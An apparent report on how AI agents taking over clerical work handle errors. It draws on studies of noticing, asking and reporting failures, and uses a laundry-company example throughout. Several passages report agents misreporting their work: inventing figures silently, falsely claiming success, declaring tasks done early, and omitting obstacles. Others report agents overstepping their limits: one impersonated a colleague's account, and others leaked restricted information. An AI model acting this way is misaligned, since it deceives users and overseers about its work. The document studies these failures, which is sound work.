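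If the laundry company dismisses its clerk, it loses both her repairs and the person who could have explained things to the agent. The loss may not show at first. An agent that starts with a good list of building names will do well until the company renumbers another building. The clerk would have heard about that from the engineers, but now somebody has to remember to update the list. The Canadian pay centre at Miramichi suffered this kind of loss even though no agent was involved.

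### Who picks up the work

When the work of fixing errors shifts to someone else, it doesn't necessarily go to the person best able to do it. *Frontstage Mediation Work* (Sohn, Kwak and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean service run by Hyundai in which several passengers share a vehicle. Software chooses the route and the order of stops, and changes both as new requests come in, so the vehicle may turn away from one passenger's destination to collect another.

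Drivers watched passengers' faces in the mirror when a detour appeared on the screen. They apologised for delays they hadn't caused and made up plausible reasons for routes that nobody had explained to them. They also let people off near the official stops or took shortcuts. One driver said of accumulated delays, "I just start speeding to make up for the lost time." Passengers' ratings counted towards the drivers' evaluations, so drivers had their own reasons to keep people happy. None of this work was in their job descriptions or the performance figures. The system might log that a driver had left the route, but not why, so a helpful driver could look disobedient.

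The software was usually doing what its designers intended, so the drivers were mostly absorbing annoyance rather than errors. The interviews took place within about two years of the service's launch in 2021 and concerned dispatch software, not a language model. They are good evidence that automated decisions create unrecorded work for whoever deals with the customer, but weaker evidence about what would happen to a clerk's repairs. In the laundry company, the driver's equivalent might be the engineer who meets the contractor on site and has to explain why the office has paid one bill and queried another.

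Larsen-Ledet (2026) observes in *Generative AI at Work* that people who instruct an AI system take on the work of spelling out things a coworker would take for granted, such as that slides should follow the institution's template. Larsen-Ledet calls this "mundane articulation" when it only makes the output usable, and "productive articulation" when explaining a task helps people think it through. For instance, telling the agent every month that Unit 4 means Unit 6 would be mundane, but telling it when to hold a payment could be productive if it made the company decide who may dispute a bill. The distinction rests on argument, not new data, and Larsen-Ledet accepts that the same explanation may be mundane in one situation and productive in another.

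Someone may also have to fix the AI's inputs. *Making AI Functional with Workarounds* describes a university project to let non-technical staff query a staff development fund's records through Microsoft Copilot. One faculty's transaction log was expected to exceed 35,000 rows a year, more than the model could take in at once. A project member privately wrote a program to join and summarise the records, and Copilot worked from the summaries. To colleagues, the tool seemed to work by itself, but it depended on this unofficial program and the one person who understood it.

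An agent can later take over a repair that has moved to a person. Several current agents can write and run their own code, which might make that program unnecessary. Gruenbaum and colleagues tested GPT-6 Astra on 27 questions that needed only calculation from the fictional company's records. It answered 8 correctly without running code and 24 with it. Running code made no such difference on the eight questions with hidden facts.

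### The checks that builders add

Builders can also write buffers into the workflow. Tang and colleagues found that 1,829 of the 6,003 n8n workflows (30%) used some of the platform's own error handling. To see whether it protected against bad output from the model, they traced each error-handling setting back through the earlier steps. They counted a setting only if they reached a language model before a tool or another error handler. On this fairly strict test, 684 workflows (11%) had error handling tied to the model's output.

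Most of the error handling was simple. The most common settings made the workflow continue after an error, retry the step, or pass something on even when data was missing. Retrying helps when a service is briefly unavailable. But if a model reads £1,400 as £14,000, the step finishes without an error, so the workflow doesn't retry it. A setting that keeps the workflow going can even hide a breakdown that people would otherwise have noticed.

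In 2,509 other workflows (42%), the model's output passed through some logic, such as a condition or a format check, before it could reach an outside service. Only 167 (3%) had a detectable point where a person had to approve the action. A further 1,363 had no detectable path from the model to an outside action, so a mistake there would have been less likely to spread.

One of the workflows processes invoices that users upload to Slack, a messaging service. Software turns each image into text, and Claude picks out details such as the supplier and the amount due. The workflow then tidies up the output, looks for duplicates among the new invoices, and compares the rest with a database of earlier ones. If a case is ambiguous, the workflow messages a person, who can mark the invoice as paid or unpaid, or archive it.

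This is much better protected than most of the others, and a person does some of the clerk's work. But it might miss the March visit, which the contractor billed as one line in a larger invoice. The checks also don't fully compare Claude's reading with the original document, so a wrong but believable amount could get through.

The figures cover only publicly shared files, many of which may be demonstrations or starting points. Private workflows could have more checks or fewer, and it's impossible to tell from the files whether a check works when something goes wrong. There may also be safeguards outside the files. For example, an accounting system might refuse large payments, a bank might question a new account number, or a manager might read the agent's work every morning.

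An agent's repairs can keep a problem from reaching even a sensible outside check. Suppose the laundry company requires a manager to approve any payment over £5,000. The contractor's original invoice of £5,200 would have gone to the manager, who might have heard about the faulty motor. The agent correctly removes the £800 for the March visit, so the company pays the remaining £4,400 without anyone looking at it.

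## Can AI agents catch the errors themselves?

Within a few minutes, the laundry company's clerk noticed that the £1,400 service charge was double the usual price, saw that it could be either a mistake or a price rise, phoned the contractor instead of guessing, and told the clerk at the next desk what she had learned. An AI agent that takes over this work needs the same four abilities: noticing that an input is wrong, working out what was meant, knowing when to ask, and telling someone.

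An agent can have some of these abilities without the others. If it notices nothing, it pays the £1,400. If it notices but doesn't ask, it might cut the bill to £700, which would be wrong if the contractor had raised its prices. Researchers tested all four abilities in 2025 and 2026, but mostly in separate experiments, with different models and in simulated offices.

### Noticing that an input is wrong

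In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) planted faults in the software tools that agents used to work through 24 tasks in simulated systems, such as ones for managing files, trading shares and booking travel. In some trials, a call to a tool returned an error message because the tool had timed out, was no longer available, or rejected the request after a field was renamed. In others, the tool seemed to work but returned a wrong value, such as a number that was off by 20% to 60% or a list with an item missing.

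Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials with an error message, but in only 58.8% of trials with a wrong value. They also reported problems in 26.8% of comparable trials where nothing had gone wrong, so part of the 58.8% may be coincidence. If agents would have made those background reports anyway, they noticed about 44% of the remaining wrong values:

(58.8 − 26.8) / (100 − 26.8) ≈ 44%

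An agent can recognise an error message by reading it, but to recognise a wrong value it has to compare the value with something else, such as the size of the fuel tank or the length of the same list a moment earlier. The American nurses who kept logbooks had similar trouble noticing the doses they forgot.

Versions of the models that reason at length before acting noticed faults 9.3 percentage points less often than the ordinary versions, though they were more likely to change their next action. Kraishan also told two versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 to check every result briefly, but this didn't improve their detection of wrong values, which went from 60.6% to 59.6%. The six models tested were versions of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek and Qwen3, none of them among the strongest of late 2026. The study judged detection by what agents wrote, so a fault that an agent noticed but didn't mention counted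 as missed.

A newer system failed in much the same way in *OfficePrism* (2026), a test of office tasks from November. The coding agent Claude Code, running a model called Kimi K3, had to check the contracts of three employees in a fraud investigation and file an alert naming those whose contracts ended before 31 December 2025. When the database rejected one of its entries, the agent corrected it and created the ticket. It had also found all three contract dates, but it reasoned about them incorrectly and gave a fluent, confident answer. The researchers chose this case to illustrate a type of failure, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

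Agents often have evidence of an error and don't act on it. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, analysed 95 failed runs from public collections, in which teams of agents had mostly been answering research questions. In 68 of the runs (72%), something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed. Agents acted on this evidence in 7 runs. In 41, an agent had the evidence but never mentioned it, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent responsible for checking noted that the distances to some gyms were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified.

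The errors usually began early, less than a fifth of the way through the run. The agents reused an error or passed it on a median of five times before it produced a visible symptom. In the 88 cases where the gap could be measured in steps of the run, the median was 5.5. By the time the symptom appeared, a wrong fact had often become part of a plan or a message to another agent. A problem was flagged in 29 runs, but no response removed the error completely. Typically, the agents made a new plan that kept the same wrong belief.

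Like accident records, these figures leave out errors that were caught in time. A run where an agent caught the error and succeeded would not be in the sample, so 7 out of 68 isn't a catch rate. The logs also came from older systems, and Claude analyzed them without a second reading by a person. People had already marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs, and in 59% of those Claude placed the origin within one step of their mark.

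Agents seem to do better when their only job is to look for errors. Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, built five small simulated workplaces in which agents with different roles handled requests together. They gave the logs of 100 runs to an auditing agent based on GPT-5.6 Sol, which found all 44 runs that contained the failure the researchers were looking for. It also reported problems in 33 of the other 56 runs, and some of those problems may have been real. An auditor based on a different model, Grok 4.20, found only 18 of the 44.

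Who supplies the information can matter too. In one of the simulated workplaces, someone wrongly blamed an incident on a supplier. The reviewing agents endorsed the claim in 1.7% of runs when it came from an intern, but in 20% when it came from a vice-president with power over the reviewer. They also opened fewer of the records that would have shown the real cause when the vice-president made the claim. An agent that checks a senior manager's expenses may therefore need protection from pressure, much as a junior nurse does when questioning a consultant.

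Other researchers plant mistakes in documents instead of tools. In *Are Large Language Models Reliable Reviewers?* (2026), finance experts collected typical errors, and a language model inserted versions of them into real documents. The errors included conflicting clauses, wrong legal references, contradictory dates and sums that didn't add up. A careful reader could find most of these using the document and general knowledge. An agent that scored well on such a test might still pay for the laundry's faulty motor, because nothing in the invoice was wrong.

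### Working out what was meant

An agent that finds a gap or a fault still has to decide what belongs there. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (Wang, Shao and colleagues, 2025) compared 48 freelancers hired online with four agent set-ups on 16 tasks. The agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and OpenHands running either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4. One task was to copy figures from images of bills into a spreadsheet, which people found trivial. An agent that couldn't read the images invented plausible figures and entered them without mentioning it.

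In another task, an agent had trouble extracting the numbers from company reports the user had supplied, so it searched the web for reports and used those instead. This may have done no harm, because the reports were public, but a company's private accounts have no substitute online. Both agents worked around a problem, and the user had no way of knowing there had been one.

The agent with the bills filled in the spreadsheet correctly once the researchers showed it how a person had done the work, by opening the bills one at a time and then combining the figures. Newer models would probably read the bills without this help, but they will still come across missing or illegible pages, and will then need to leave a cell blank instead of guessing.

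*Beyond the All-in-One Agent* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) introduced a benchmark that simulates a company with 11 agents in six departments. Some tasks asked an agent to update an existing database record, such as an IT incident. Agents sometimes searched with the wrong kind of identifier, failed to find the record and created a new one. The company then had two records of one incident, and the original still held the old information.

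This happened with several models, and the researchers consider it especially harmful because the wrong record stays in the system. Suppose the laundry's agent can't find the pump contractor, so it creates a second supplier account. If the duplicate check compares only bills from the same supplier, it will miss a second bill for the March visit, and the agent's workaround will have caused a silent failure.

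DeepSeek-V4-Pro did best of the 12 models in this benchmark, completing 62% of the 300 tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 53% and GPT-5.4 completed 42%. DeepSeek's model often checked the state of the database repeatedly before finishing, which made it more reliable but more expensive to run. Strong models often succeeded at more than 80% of the individual roles, so much of the difficulty lay in passing the right information between agents.

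People also leave things out of requests because they expect others to know them. *π-Bench* (2026) tests whether personal assistants can work out such unstated requirements over several sessions. Agents often gave a plausible answer to the literal request but didn't address the unstated requirements until the user spelled them out. Some read a message in isolation even when an earlier session contained what they needed, whereas a clerk who had worked with the same manager for years would seldom need to be told the same thing twice.

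Marking only an agent's final answers can overstate its reliability, because a correct answer doesn't prove that the agent understood the request. In Dutta and Moharir (2026), *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents*, Claude Haiku 4.5 answered 100 questions by writing database queries. It got between 20 and 24 right, depending on how the researchers worded the instructions, but 46% to 59% of those correct answers came from queries that failed the researchers' checks. A query might leave trial customers in the sales figures and still name the right region because there were few trial customers that quarter, then give a wrong answer the next quarter. These percentages rest on only 11 to 13 answers each, and on a small model.

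### Knowing when to ask

If the documents leave more than one possibility open, the agent can ask the user. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) tested three models on office tasks that lacked necessary information and gave them a tool for asking the user questions. Out of 100 sessions each, GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Claude did ask, their first question came on average about halfway through the work, so some of their earlier work may have been based on a guess.

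Telling a model to ask more questions can make it ask too many. In *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, Li, Wu and Meng (2026) found that models with such instructions either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They instead train the model with two rewards. One depends on how much the user's reply raises the probability of the correct answer, which favours useful questions. The other depends on whether the request was ambiguous, which discourages unnecessary questions.

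Training agents to ask better questions can reduce the burden on people. In *Asking What Matters* (2026), a model trained to ask relevant, answerable questions about software tasks did as well as GPT-5 while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. But the users were simulated, and a real site manager who gets three questions about every invoice may start approving invoices without reading them.

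A simple calculation shows when a question is worth asking. Suppose a wrong guess would cost *L*, the agent's guess has a probability *p* of being wrong, and a question costs *c* in somebody's time. If the answer is always right, the agent should ask when

*p* > *c* / *L*

Five minutes of a manager's time might cost £2.50. With £700 at stake, the agent should ask if the probability that its guess is wrong, *p*, is above about 0.4%, so it should ask even when it is 99% sure. With £4 at stake, it should ask only if *p* is at least 62.5%. If the manager answers carefully only half the time and otherwise approves whatever the agent has guessed, both thresholds double, and asking about the £4 is never worthwhile because the threshold exceeds 100%. The hard part for an agent is estimating *p*, since it may be confident precisely because it has missed something.

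OpenAI describes a similar policy for its GPT-6 Astra model, released in September 2026. According to OpenAI, the model fills in routine gaps from context and asks focused questions when the answer could change the outcome. If nobody replies, it proceeds on sensible assumptions where appropriate but waits on consequential decisions. This is OpenAI's own account, and it doesn't cover how often the model misjudges which decisions are consequential.

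An agent also has to ask the right person. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to get a file location from a colleague called Alex Turner. The agent wrote a sensible question, but it renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner" and sent the question to somebody else. It then reported for 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply.

Ma and colleagues tested more systematically how agents choose a person. In one of their test workplaces, agents had to send a contract to a suitable reviewer, but only one reviewer had access to the relevant company policy. The agents bypassed that reviewer in 149 of 240 runs (62%), often because another seemed more confident. They were also less likely to find the contract's decisive flaw in those runs. The bypass rate ranged from 4 of 24 runs with GPT-5.6 Terra to 22 of 24 with Mistral Large 3. Of the changes tested,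 removing time pressure helped most.

Later steps stopped many of these failures, and the whole chain of mistakes continued through to approval in only 6 of the 240 runs. Another of the workplaces had less protection. An agent there passed requests for restricted information to a specialist agent, which could have asked what the requester was allowed to see. It never asked in 90 runs, and unauthorised people received restricted information in 70 of them. The requests came from a colleague, so the specialist had no obvious reason to be suspicious.

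### Telling someone

An agent that can't fix a problem can still tell the user about it. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested whether models do this when the failure is impossible to overlook. Each of 100 tasks included a record of a tool failure, such as a missing attachment, a refused login or a crashed program, and the model only had to write the reply to the user. Six models answered under three sets of instructions, and people rated all 3,600 replies.

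| Instructions | False claims of success | Invented details | Useful replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Be accurate and helpful | 22.8% | 28.3% | 74.9% |
| Also disclose any failure | 9.3% | 14.3% | 89.2% |
| Fill in a structured report | 0.8% | 0.8% | 98.8% |

The structured report had fields for status, evidence, limitation and next action. With it, false claims of success fell from 34% to zero for Claude Sonnet 5 and from 25% to 2% for GPT-5.6 Terra. The evidence field may have helped by making the model state what it had observed, but the researchers changed the wording and the format together, so they can't tell which mattered.

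The models made most of their false claims when users pressured them. For the three models tested first, the false-claim rate was close to zero when the request was neutral, but 85% when it forced a choice between set answers. An office form that offers only "approved" and "rejected" might have a similar effect. Every task in the experiment contained a failure, so the results can't show whether the structured report would also cause false alarms when the agents' tools were working.

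OpenAI's November results suggest that models that behave better don't always report problems better. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that the two new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks than GPT-6 Astra had. In two tests, however, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Added instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced these omissions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that some early users saw the models declare tasks finished too soon, while OpenAI thought that some reviewers had missed its last-minute improvements.

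Instructions seem to work better for reporting errors than for noticing them. Telling Claude Haiku 4.5 to check its results made no difference in Kraishan's experiment, but instructions to report failures helped in both Zhu's tests and OpenAI's. This is probably because an agent that reports a missing file has already detected it. The comparison is rough, since the experiments used different models and tasks, but it suggests that a company can improve an agent's reports with fairly little effort and will still need another way to catch wrong values.

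A report can also change as agents pass it along. In a third workplace built by Ma and colleagues, a finance manager might say that he personally favoured a discount that the pricing committee hadn't approved. A summary would then drop the qualification, and an email would tell the customer that the discount was approved. The final email misstated the status of the discount in 38 of 150 runs. Wrong information appeared somewhere along the way in 96 cases, but the agents absorbed the error in 60 of them, correcting it before it reached the customer, even though nobody had given them that task.

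Sometimes no agent is left to report anything. Wang, Wen and colleagues also searched the logs of 58 runs by one system and found that 26 had ended when the model provider's content filter blocked a request. In 25 of these, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had produced. A more honest agent would not have prevented this, because the fault was in the software.

### Checking every record

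Agents could help catch errors even if they were no better than an attentive clerk on any single invoice. A clerk can study only so many invoices, and is less attentive at the end of a long day. An agent can compare every invoice with every past payment, at any hour, and check the last as carefully as the first. It can still fail at long tasks, as the enterprise benchmark showed, but a company can start the agent afresh for each invoice.

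Suppose 100 of 10,000 invoices a year contain errors that are visible in the documents, and an agent flags 90 of those invoices along with 5% of the correct ones. Somebody then has to check 585 invoices, about 15% of which are wrong. At two minutes each, that takes under 20 hours a year. Reading all 10,000 at the same speed would take about 333 hours, and a tired reader could easily miss more than the ten errors the agent missed. If the agent wrongly flagged 27% of the correct invoices, roughly the background rate in Kraishan's experiment, checking the flagged invoices would take about 92 hours, and whoever checked them might stop paying attention.

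Agents are also fast and cheap. On tasks that both completed, the agents in the study by Wang, Shao and colleagues took 88.3% less time than people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 or $2.39 depending on the model. If a person then spent half the original working time checking the result, the total would still be at most about $15. But the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than people's, so some of the work would also have to be redone.

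People who handed over whole tasks may not have saved time. Freelancers in the study could choose whether to use AI tools, and those who relied on AI for a whole task took 17.7% longer than those who worked without it, partly because they had to check and debug its output. Those who used AI for a single step were 24.3% faster. The evidence for the slowdown is weak because, based on the study's percentages, only about 12 of the 48 workers used AI, and only about three of those automated the whole task. The researchers add that workers with less expertise were more likely to automate whole tasks, and their lack of expertise would also have slowed them down.

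Changing the workflow can prevent some failures. After the auditing agent had diagnosed the problems in the five simulated workplaces, another agent redesigned the steps and a third reviewed the changes. The original failures then occurred in only 3 of 100 new runs. To protect restricted information, the redesign sent the requester's permissions with each request, and disclosures fell to zero in 20 runs. Each retest used a single model, and the auditor found 30 other problems in the new runs. Still, the agents had found and removed causes of failure, which busy nurses rarely had time to do.

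The models are also changing quickly. OpenAI said in September that GPT-6 Astra was significantly less likely than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, to take potentially destructive actions such as unauthorised transactions. Most of the experiments on noticing and asking used older or smaller models, so their percentages probably understate what the best agents can now do. But abilities may not all improve at the same rate, since GPT-6.2 became worse at mentioning obstacles in two tests. None of these experiments gave experienced staff and current agents the same planted errors, so they don't show which would catch more in a particular office.

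### Repairs that only the agent knows about

An agent that quietly fills in missing order numbers can hide the purchasing department's fault more completely than the clerks did. Suppose 600 of the laundry company's 10,000 invoices arrive without an order number. Ten clerks would each look up about one a week, and two of them might eventually complain about it over lunch. A single agent can fix all 600 without anyone in the accounts office getting annoyed or talking about the problem.

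Unlike the nurse who leaves no note, an agent can have its every action logged automatically. But the log only helps if it describes what happened and someone reads it. Wang, Shao and colleagues found that agents rarely described their departures from the instructions. The agent that invented figures for the bills recorded the step as creating a program to extract data from receipts, so a manager skimming that line would have seen nothing wrong.

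Replacing an agent is also risky if it has been fixing errors without reporting them. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September and GPT-6.2 in November, with other versions in between, and a company may switch models for the lower price alone. If the old model had been adding missing order numbers and the new one rejects those invoices, suppliers will be paid late and staff won't know why. If the new one guesses the numbers instead, the failure may go unnoticed for months. The switch would be like losing an experienced clerk, except that the company might not realise it had lost anything.

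If an agent reported every repair separately, its 600 emails a year about order numbers would soon go unread. A weekly count grouped by cause would be more useful. If it showed twelve missing order numbers, nine of them from the same depot, somebody could phone the depot. The structured report that Zhu and colleagues tested could be adapted for this by adding a field for anything the agent had changed or filled in. However, their experiment covered only tasks that had visibly failed, and an agent that has completed a task has less reason to mention what it corrected along the way.

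## How do organisations find out what they have lost?

The laundry company has no list of the repairs its clerk made, so when an agent replaces her, nobody can check which ones have stopped. The company learns about a missing repair only when something goes wrong and somebody works out why. A manager looking through the payments might recognise the faulty motor and discover the £3,000 payment for it the same afternoon. The mistake might also go unnoticed for a month, until the engineer asks why the contractor won't replace the motor, or for a year, until the motor fails after the guarantee has run out. A late discovery usually costs more, and by then fewer people remember that a clerk used to hear about such problems at lunch.

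### Someone looks at the output

People usually find a missing repair fastest by looking at a result and thinking it odd. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) studied a live personal assistant built on language models. The assistant runs about 40 scheduled jobs, such as sorting notes and writing digests, and sends the results to its owner through messaging apps. Over eight weeks between April and June 2026, Wu documented 22 incidents in which the system was failing while its automated indicators stayed green. A person discovered about 70% of these failures by looking at the output, typically noticing that a digest looked shallow or an analysis hadn't arrived. The system's 4,286 automated tests and 827 further checks stayed green through most of the incidents.

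The tests were bound to do badly in this comparison, because a fault that a test caught straight away never became a silent incident. The 70% is a share of only those failures that got past the automated checks and that somebody had found by June.

Wu calls the most dangerous kind of failure "fail-plausible", meaning that the system turns an internal error into a believable but false account. In one case, a job was looking for common themes in about 290 notes when a malformed character in one note caused a request to fail. The error messages ended up in the file meant for the themes. A language model then read the file and wrote a confident analysis of a nonexistent crisis at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the owner received it as an ordinary daily insight. If the job had crashed, the owner would at least have noticed that the digest was missing.

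In another incident, the assistant saw a list of relevant research papers, inferred that the owner's software project had shipped, and announced a release that hadn't happened. The owner could see at once that this was false. A new manager who had never dealt with the pump contractor would have much more trouble spotting a false but fluent note about its bills. Finding a loss this way depends on a reader who knows what a correct result looks like, and that knowledge may have left with the clerk.

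It also misses anything that nobody reads. The incidents in Wu's records went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days. The longest was a failed backup to an external disk, which people rarely check until they need it. The computer's security settings blocked both the backup and the tools that Wu ran to find the cause. Those tools returned nothing, and the system recorded the empty result as normal.

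Wu now spends half an hour a week looking at the output as a user would, with no programming allowed, and this still finds more problems than the automated checks do. A language model also reviews the previous day's output. It has found real faults, including a fabrication, but it had two bugs of its own.

All of this comes from one system and one author, Wu, who owns and runs it. Claude helped to build the system, write up the incidents and draft the paper. Wu accepts that the 70% may reflect an unusually attentive operator. In an office where an agent processes 10,000 invoices a year, nobody will read most of them, so people there would probably find a smaller share this way.

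### Corrections pile up further along

If nobody checks the output, the next person who has to use it may still notice a mistake. A laundry manager finds the pump bill under the wrong building and takes a minute to move it. Like the nurses who fetched their own linen, the manager probably won't tell anyone. If five managers each make one such correction a month, none of them has much to complain about. Together they make 60 corrections a year that the clerk used to prevent, and the company will notice only if someone counts them.

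In *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a company that did count. Taobao, a shopping site owned by the Chinese company Alibaba, had about 38,000 customer service workers who answered by text. In August 2024, Alibaba randomly assigned 302 workers to supervise an AI agent on standard enquiries while handling all their other chats themselves. Another 345 handled every chat without the agent. About 6% of the 680,676 chats in the data were standard enquiries.

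An algorithm monitored the agent and alerted the worker when the agent could not handle a question or a customer seemed frustrated. Workers could also step in before the algorithm alerted them. The table covers the 11,069 chats that the agent started and compares them with similar chats handled entirely by people.

| What happened | Share of chats | Length of chat | Customer came back within a week | Rating out of 5 |
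|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm handed over a question the agent couldn't resolve | 44% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| Algorithm handed over a frustrated customer | 9% | 41% longer | Up 6 percentage points | Down 0.93 |
| Worker stepped in first | 12% | 10% longer | Down 3 points (weak evidence) | Down 0.52 |
| Agent finished alone | 35% | 65% shorter | No clear change | Down 0.86 |

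People therefore took over about 65% of the chats. When the only problem was that the AI agent couldn't resolve a question, customers got as good a result as if a person had handled the whole chat, though it took longer.

They did much worse with customers who were already frustrated. In these chats, workers replied more slowly, sent fewer messages and put less effort into finding a solution, though they showed as much empathy as in other handovers. Lauren Lu, one of the researchers, explains in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that workers try less because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around. Their pay may also have discouraged effort, because for standard enquiries it depended on the number of chats, not the ratings.

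Customers may also distrust a person who takes over from a chatbot. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes another study in which a chatbot failed and a person then replied very quickly. Customers suspected they were still talking to a bot, and slower replies helped rebuild their trust.

The table probably exaggerates the harm of handing over frustrated customers. The researchers matched chats on characteristics such as the customer, the worker and the type of enquiry. But they selected the agent's chats in this group because the customer had become frustrated, and many of the matched customers presumably hadn't. Some frustrated customers would have given anyone a low rating. The comparison between the 302 workers and the 345 doesn't have this problem, because Alibaba assigned them at random. In that comparison, ratings for standard enquiries fell by 0.41 points overall.

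A company can use a log of handovers to learn within days which questions its agent can't answer. The log doesn't record mistakes in the chats that the agent finished alone, because the algorithm didn't trigger a handover and the worker saw no reason to step in.

### Customers complain

Customers notice some mistakes that staff miss, but their complaints are a poor count of errors. When Taobao's agent finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to come back about the same problem within a week, yet they rated the chat much lower. Wang and colleagues suggest that customers disliked how the agent communicated. A company that looked only at ratings might conclude that its agent was failing to solve problems, even if its manner was the main problem. The ratings also covered only 17% of the chats.

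Errors can also increase without anyone complaining. If the agent pays the contractor twice for the March visit, the contractor may not notice, and has little reason to phone if it does. Complaints come mostly from people who have been hurt by an error and can tell that it was one. Some of Indiana's welfare clients knew they had lost their benefits but not which mistake on the form had caused it.

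According to Tuck School of Business, Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later, replaced most of its customer service representatives with AI in 2024 to cut costs, then found that the AI struggled with complex problems and with conversations that needed sensitivity. Bussewitz (2026) reports in *What to consider if a company that made AI-related job cuts wants …* that Klarna began recruiting people for this work again in 2025. Its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, acknowledged that the company had relied too heavily on a chatbot to cut costs.

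Klarna scaled its AI back but didn't abandon it. Neither account mentions mistakes that the old representatives had been quietly correcting. The problems they describe are with a representative's main job, dealing with customers' questions, and Klarna could have seen these problems in its ordinary service figures.

### Somebody reviews an incident

After a serious enough mistake, an organisation may review what happened. Reviewers can find causes that no complaint would mention, but they start only once something has gone wrong. They also tend to look at the people and systems involved, which no longer include the clerk who would have stopped the payment.

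Wu divides the causes of each incident into the trigger that set it off, the amplifier that spread it, and the concealer that kept people from noticing. For the laundry company, the trigger might be a faulty motor, and the amplifier might be an agent that pays any bill matching an order. The concealer would be that engineers no longer talk to anyone in accounts. If the reviewers stop at the trigger, they will write a rule to hold payments for that model of motor, but the agent will still pay for other faulty equipment, such as a pump.

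Wu's own fixes sometimes stopped too early. Wu corrected one programming mistake in a single place, and two days later an automated tool put the same mistake into eight other programs. In another case, five fixes in a row failed to solve a problem that only required copying one file.

Halfway through the study, Wu reviewed the first 15 incidents to see whether the checks in place before each one could have caught it. Those checks could not have fully caught any of the incidents, though they might have given a partial warning in two cases. In 12 of the 15, the checks failed because nobody had thought of that type of problem. The checks added afterwards would at least partly block 13 of the 15 from happening again.

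Reviews therefore seem to help prevent repeat mistakes but reveal little about what else is missing. If the laundry company relied on them, it would have to make each kind of mistake at least once before it learned that the clerk had been preventing it. It would also need to ask her, or someone who had worked beside her, how she had found out about faulty parts.

### The bills arrive

Warranty claims, recalls and lawsuits usually come late, because a fault has to reach customers and cause trouble first. Recalls were costing Ford $4.8 billion a year by mid-2024, according to Rogelberg (2026), *Ford on why it hired 350 'gray beard' engineers*. In June 2026, Ford executives told reporters that they had expected too much of AI and had brought in about 350 veteran engineers over three years to help fix the problems.

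Charles Poon, who runs vehicle hardware engineering at Ford, said the company had "mistakenly" thought that "just introducing artificial intelligence" and using it with Ford's design requirements would produce a high-quality product (Quartz, 2026). He also said that Ford had paid too little attention to its most knowledgeable engineers. Many of them had left. According to TechSpot, they had learned much of what they knew by working on one vehicle after another, and often nobody had written it down, so it never reached the data Ford used to train its tools.

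The veterans now act as internal auditors with no daily production duties. They run compulsory weekly design reviews to catch ways a part could fail, before the drawings reach a factory. They also train junior engineers and rework the AI tools. The Next Web's *Ford had to rehire 350 engineers after its AI got vehicle quality wrong* (2026) reports that the rework included rebuilding the supply of training data.

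Ford's mistake mostly involved automated quality systems, not AI agents built on language models. HRreview's *Ford rehires 350 engineers after AI fails to deliver* quotes the chief operating officer, Kumar Galhotra, as saying that Ford had relied "more and more on automated quality systems" without getting the results it wanted. The article describes AI cameras that inspect vehicles and machine learning that detects faults. The case is still relevant because these tools lacked knowledge that people had carried in their heads.

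Ford also kept its AI inspection and expanded it. One system uses ordinary smartphones to photograph hose and electrical connections, and alerts a worker to a fault before the part moves down the line. By June 2026, Ford was using it in 33 plants, with more than 1,000 cameras. MENA TECH reports that another system, AiTriz, arrived in December 2024. Ford had begun hiring veterans more than a year earlier, so AiTriz's failures can't have been why the hiring began. Ford also added more than 100,000 automated tests of its vehicles' software, and these tests use AI.

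The results depend on the measure. JD Power, a market research company, asks American buyers about problems in the first 90 days of owning a new car. In its 2026 study, Ford ranked first among mainstream brands, up from tenth a year earlier. Ford scored 152 problems per 100 vehicles (JD Power, 2026), which Ford (2026) says was 41 fewer than the year before. The industry average also improved, from 192 to 175, and better cupholders contributed more to that than any other change. So perhaps 17 of Ford's 41 came from changes that helped every carmaker.

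Recalls have been slower to improve. By late June, Ford had issued 51 recalls in 2026, covering more than 11 million vehicles, more than twice as many as the next manufacturer. In December, Kalmowitz (2026), in *Ford's Major Quality Control Issues Were Linked To 2 Recent Deaths*, counted 249 recalls in two years, covering about 28 million vehicles. Galhotra calls recall and warranty costs a lagging measure. A car that Ford designed badly in 2021 can still need a recall in 2026, even if design reviews have improved since. Galhotra expects the costs to fall as newer vehicles replace older ones, but couldn't say when.

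FOX 13 reports that Ford's warranty costs were lower in 2025 than in 2024, and Whiston (2026), in *Ford Earnings*, thought the company was controlling them well. But a warranty bill mainly shows which part failed. Somebody at Ford would have to ask to find out whether a particular engineer would have noticed the weakness in the drawing.

### Former staff come back

An organisation may finally realise what it has lost when it asks former staff to return. They can often explain what they used to do, if they remember it and nobody has rearranged the work since. Some will have retired or found better jobs, and a clerk who has been away for two years won't know which buildings the company has renumbered.

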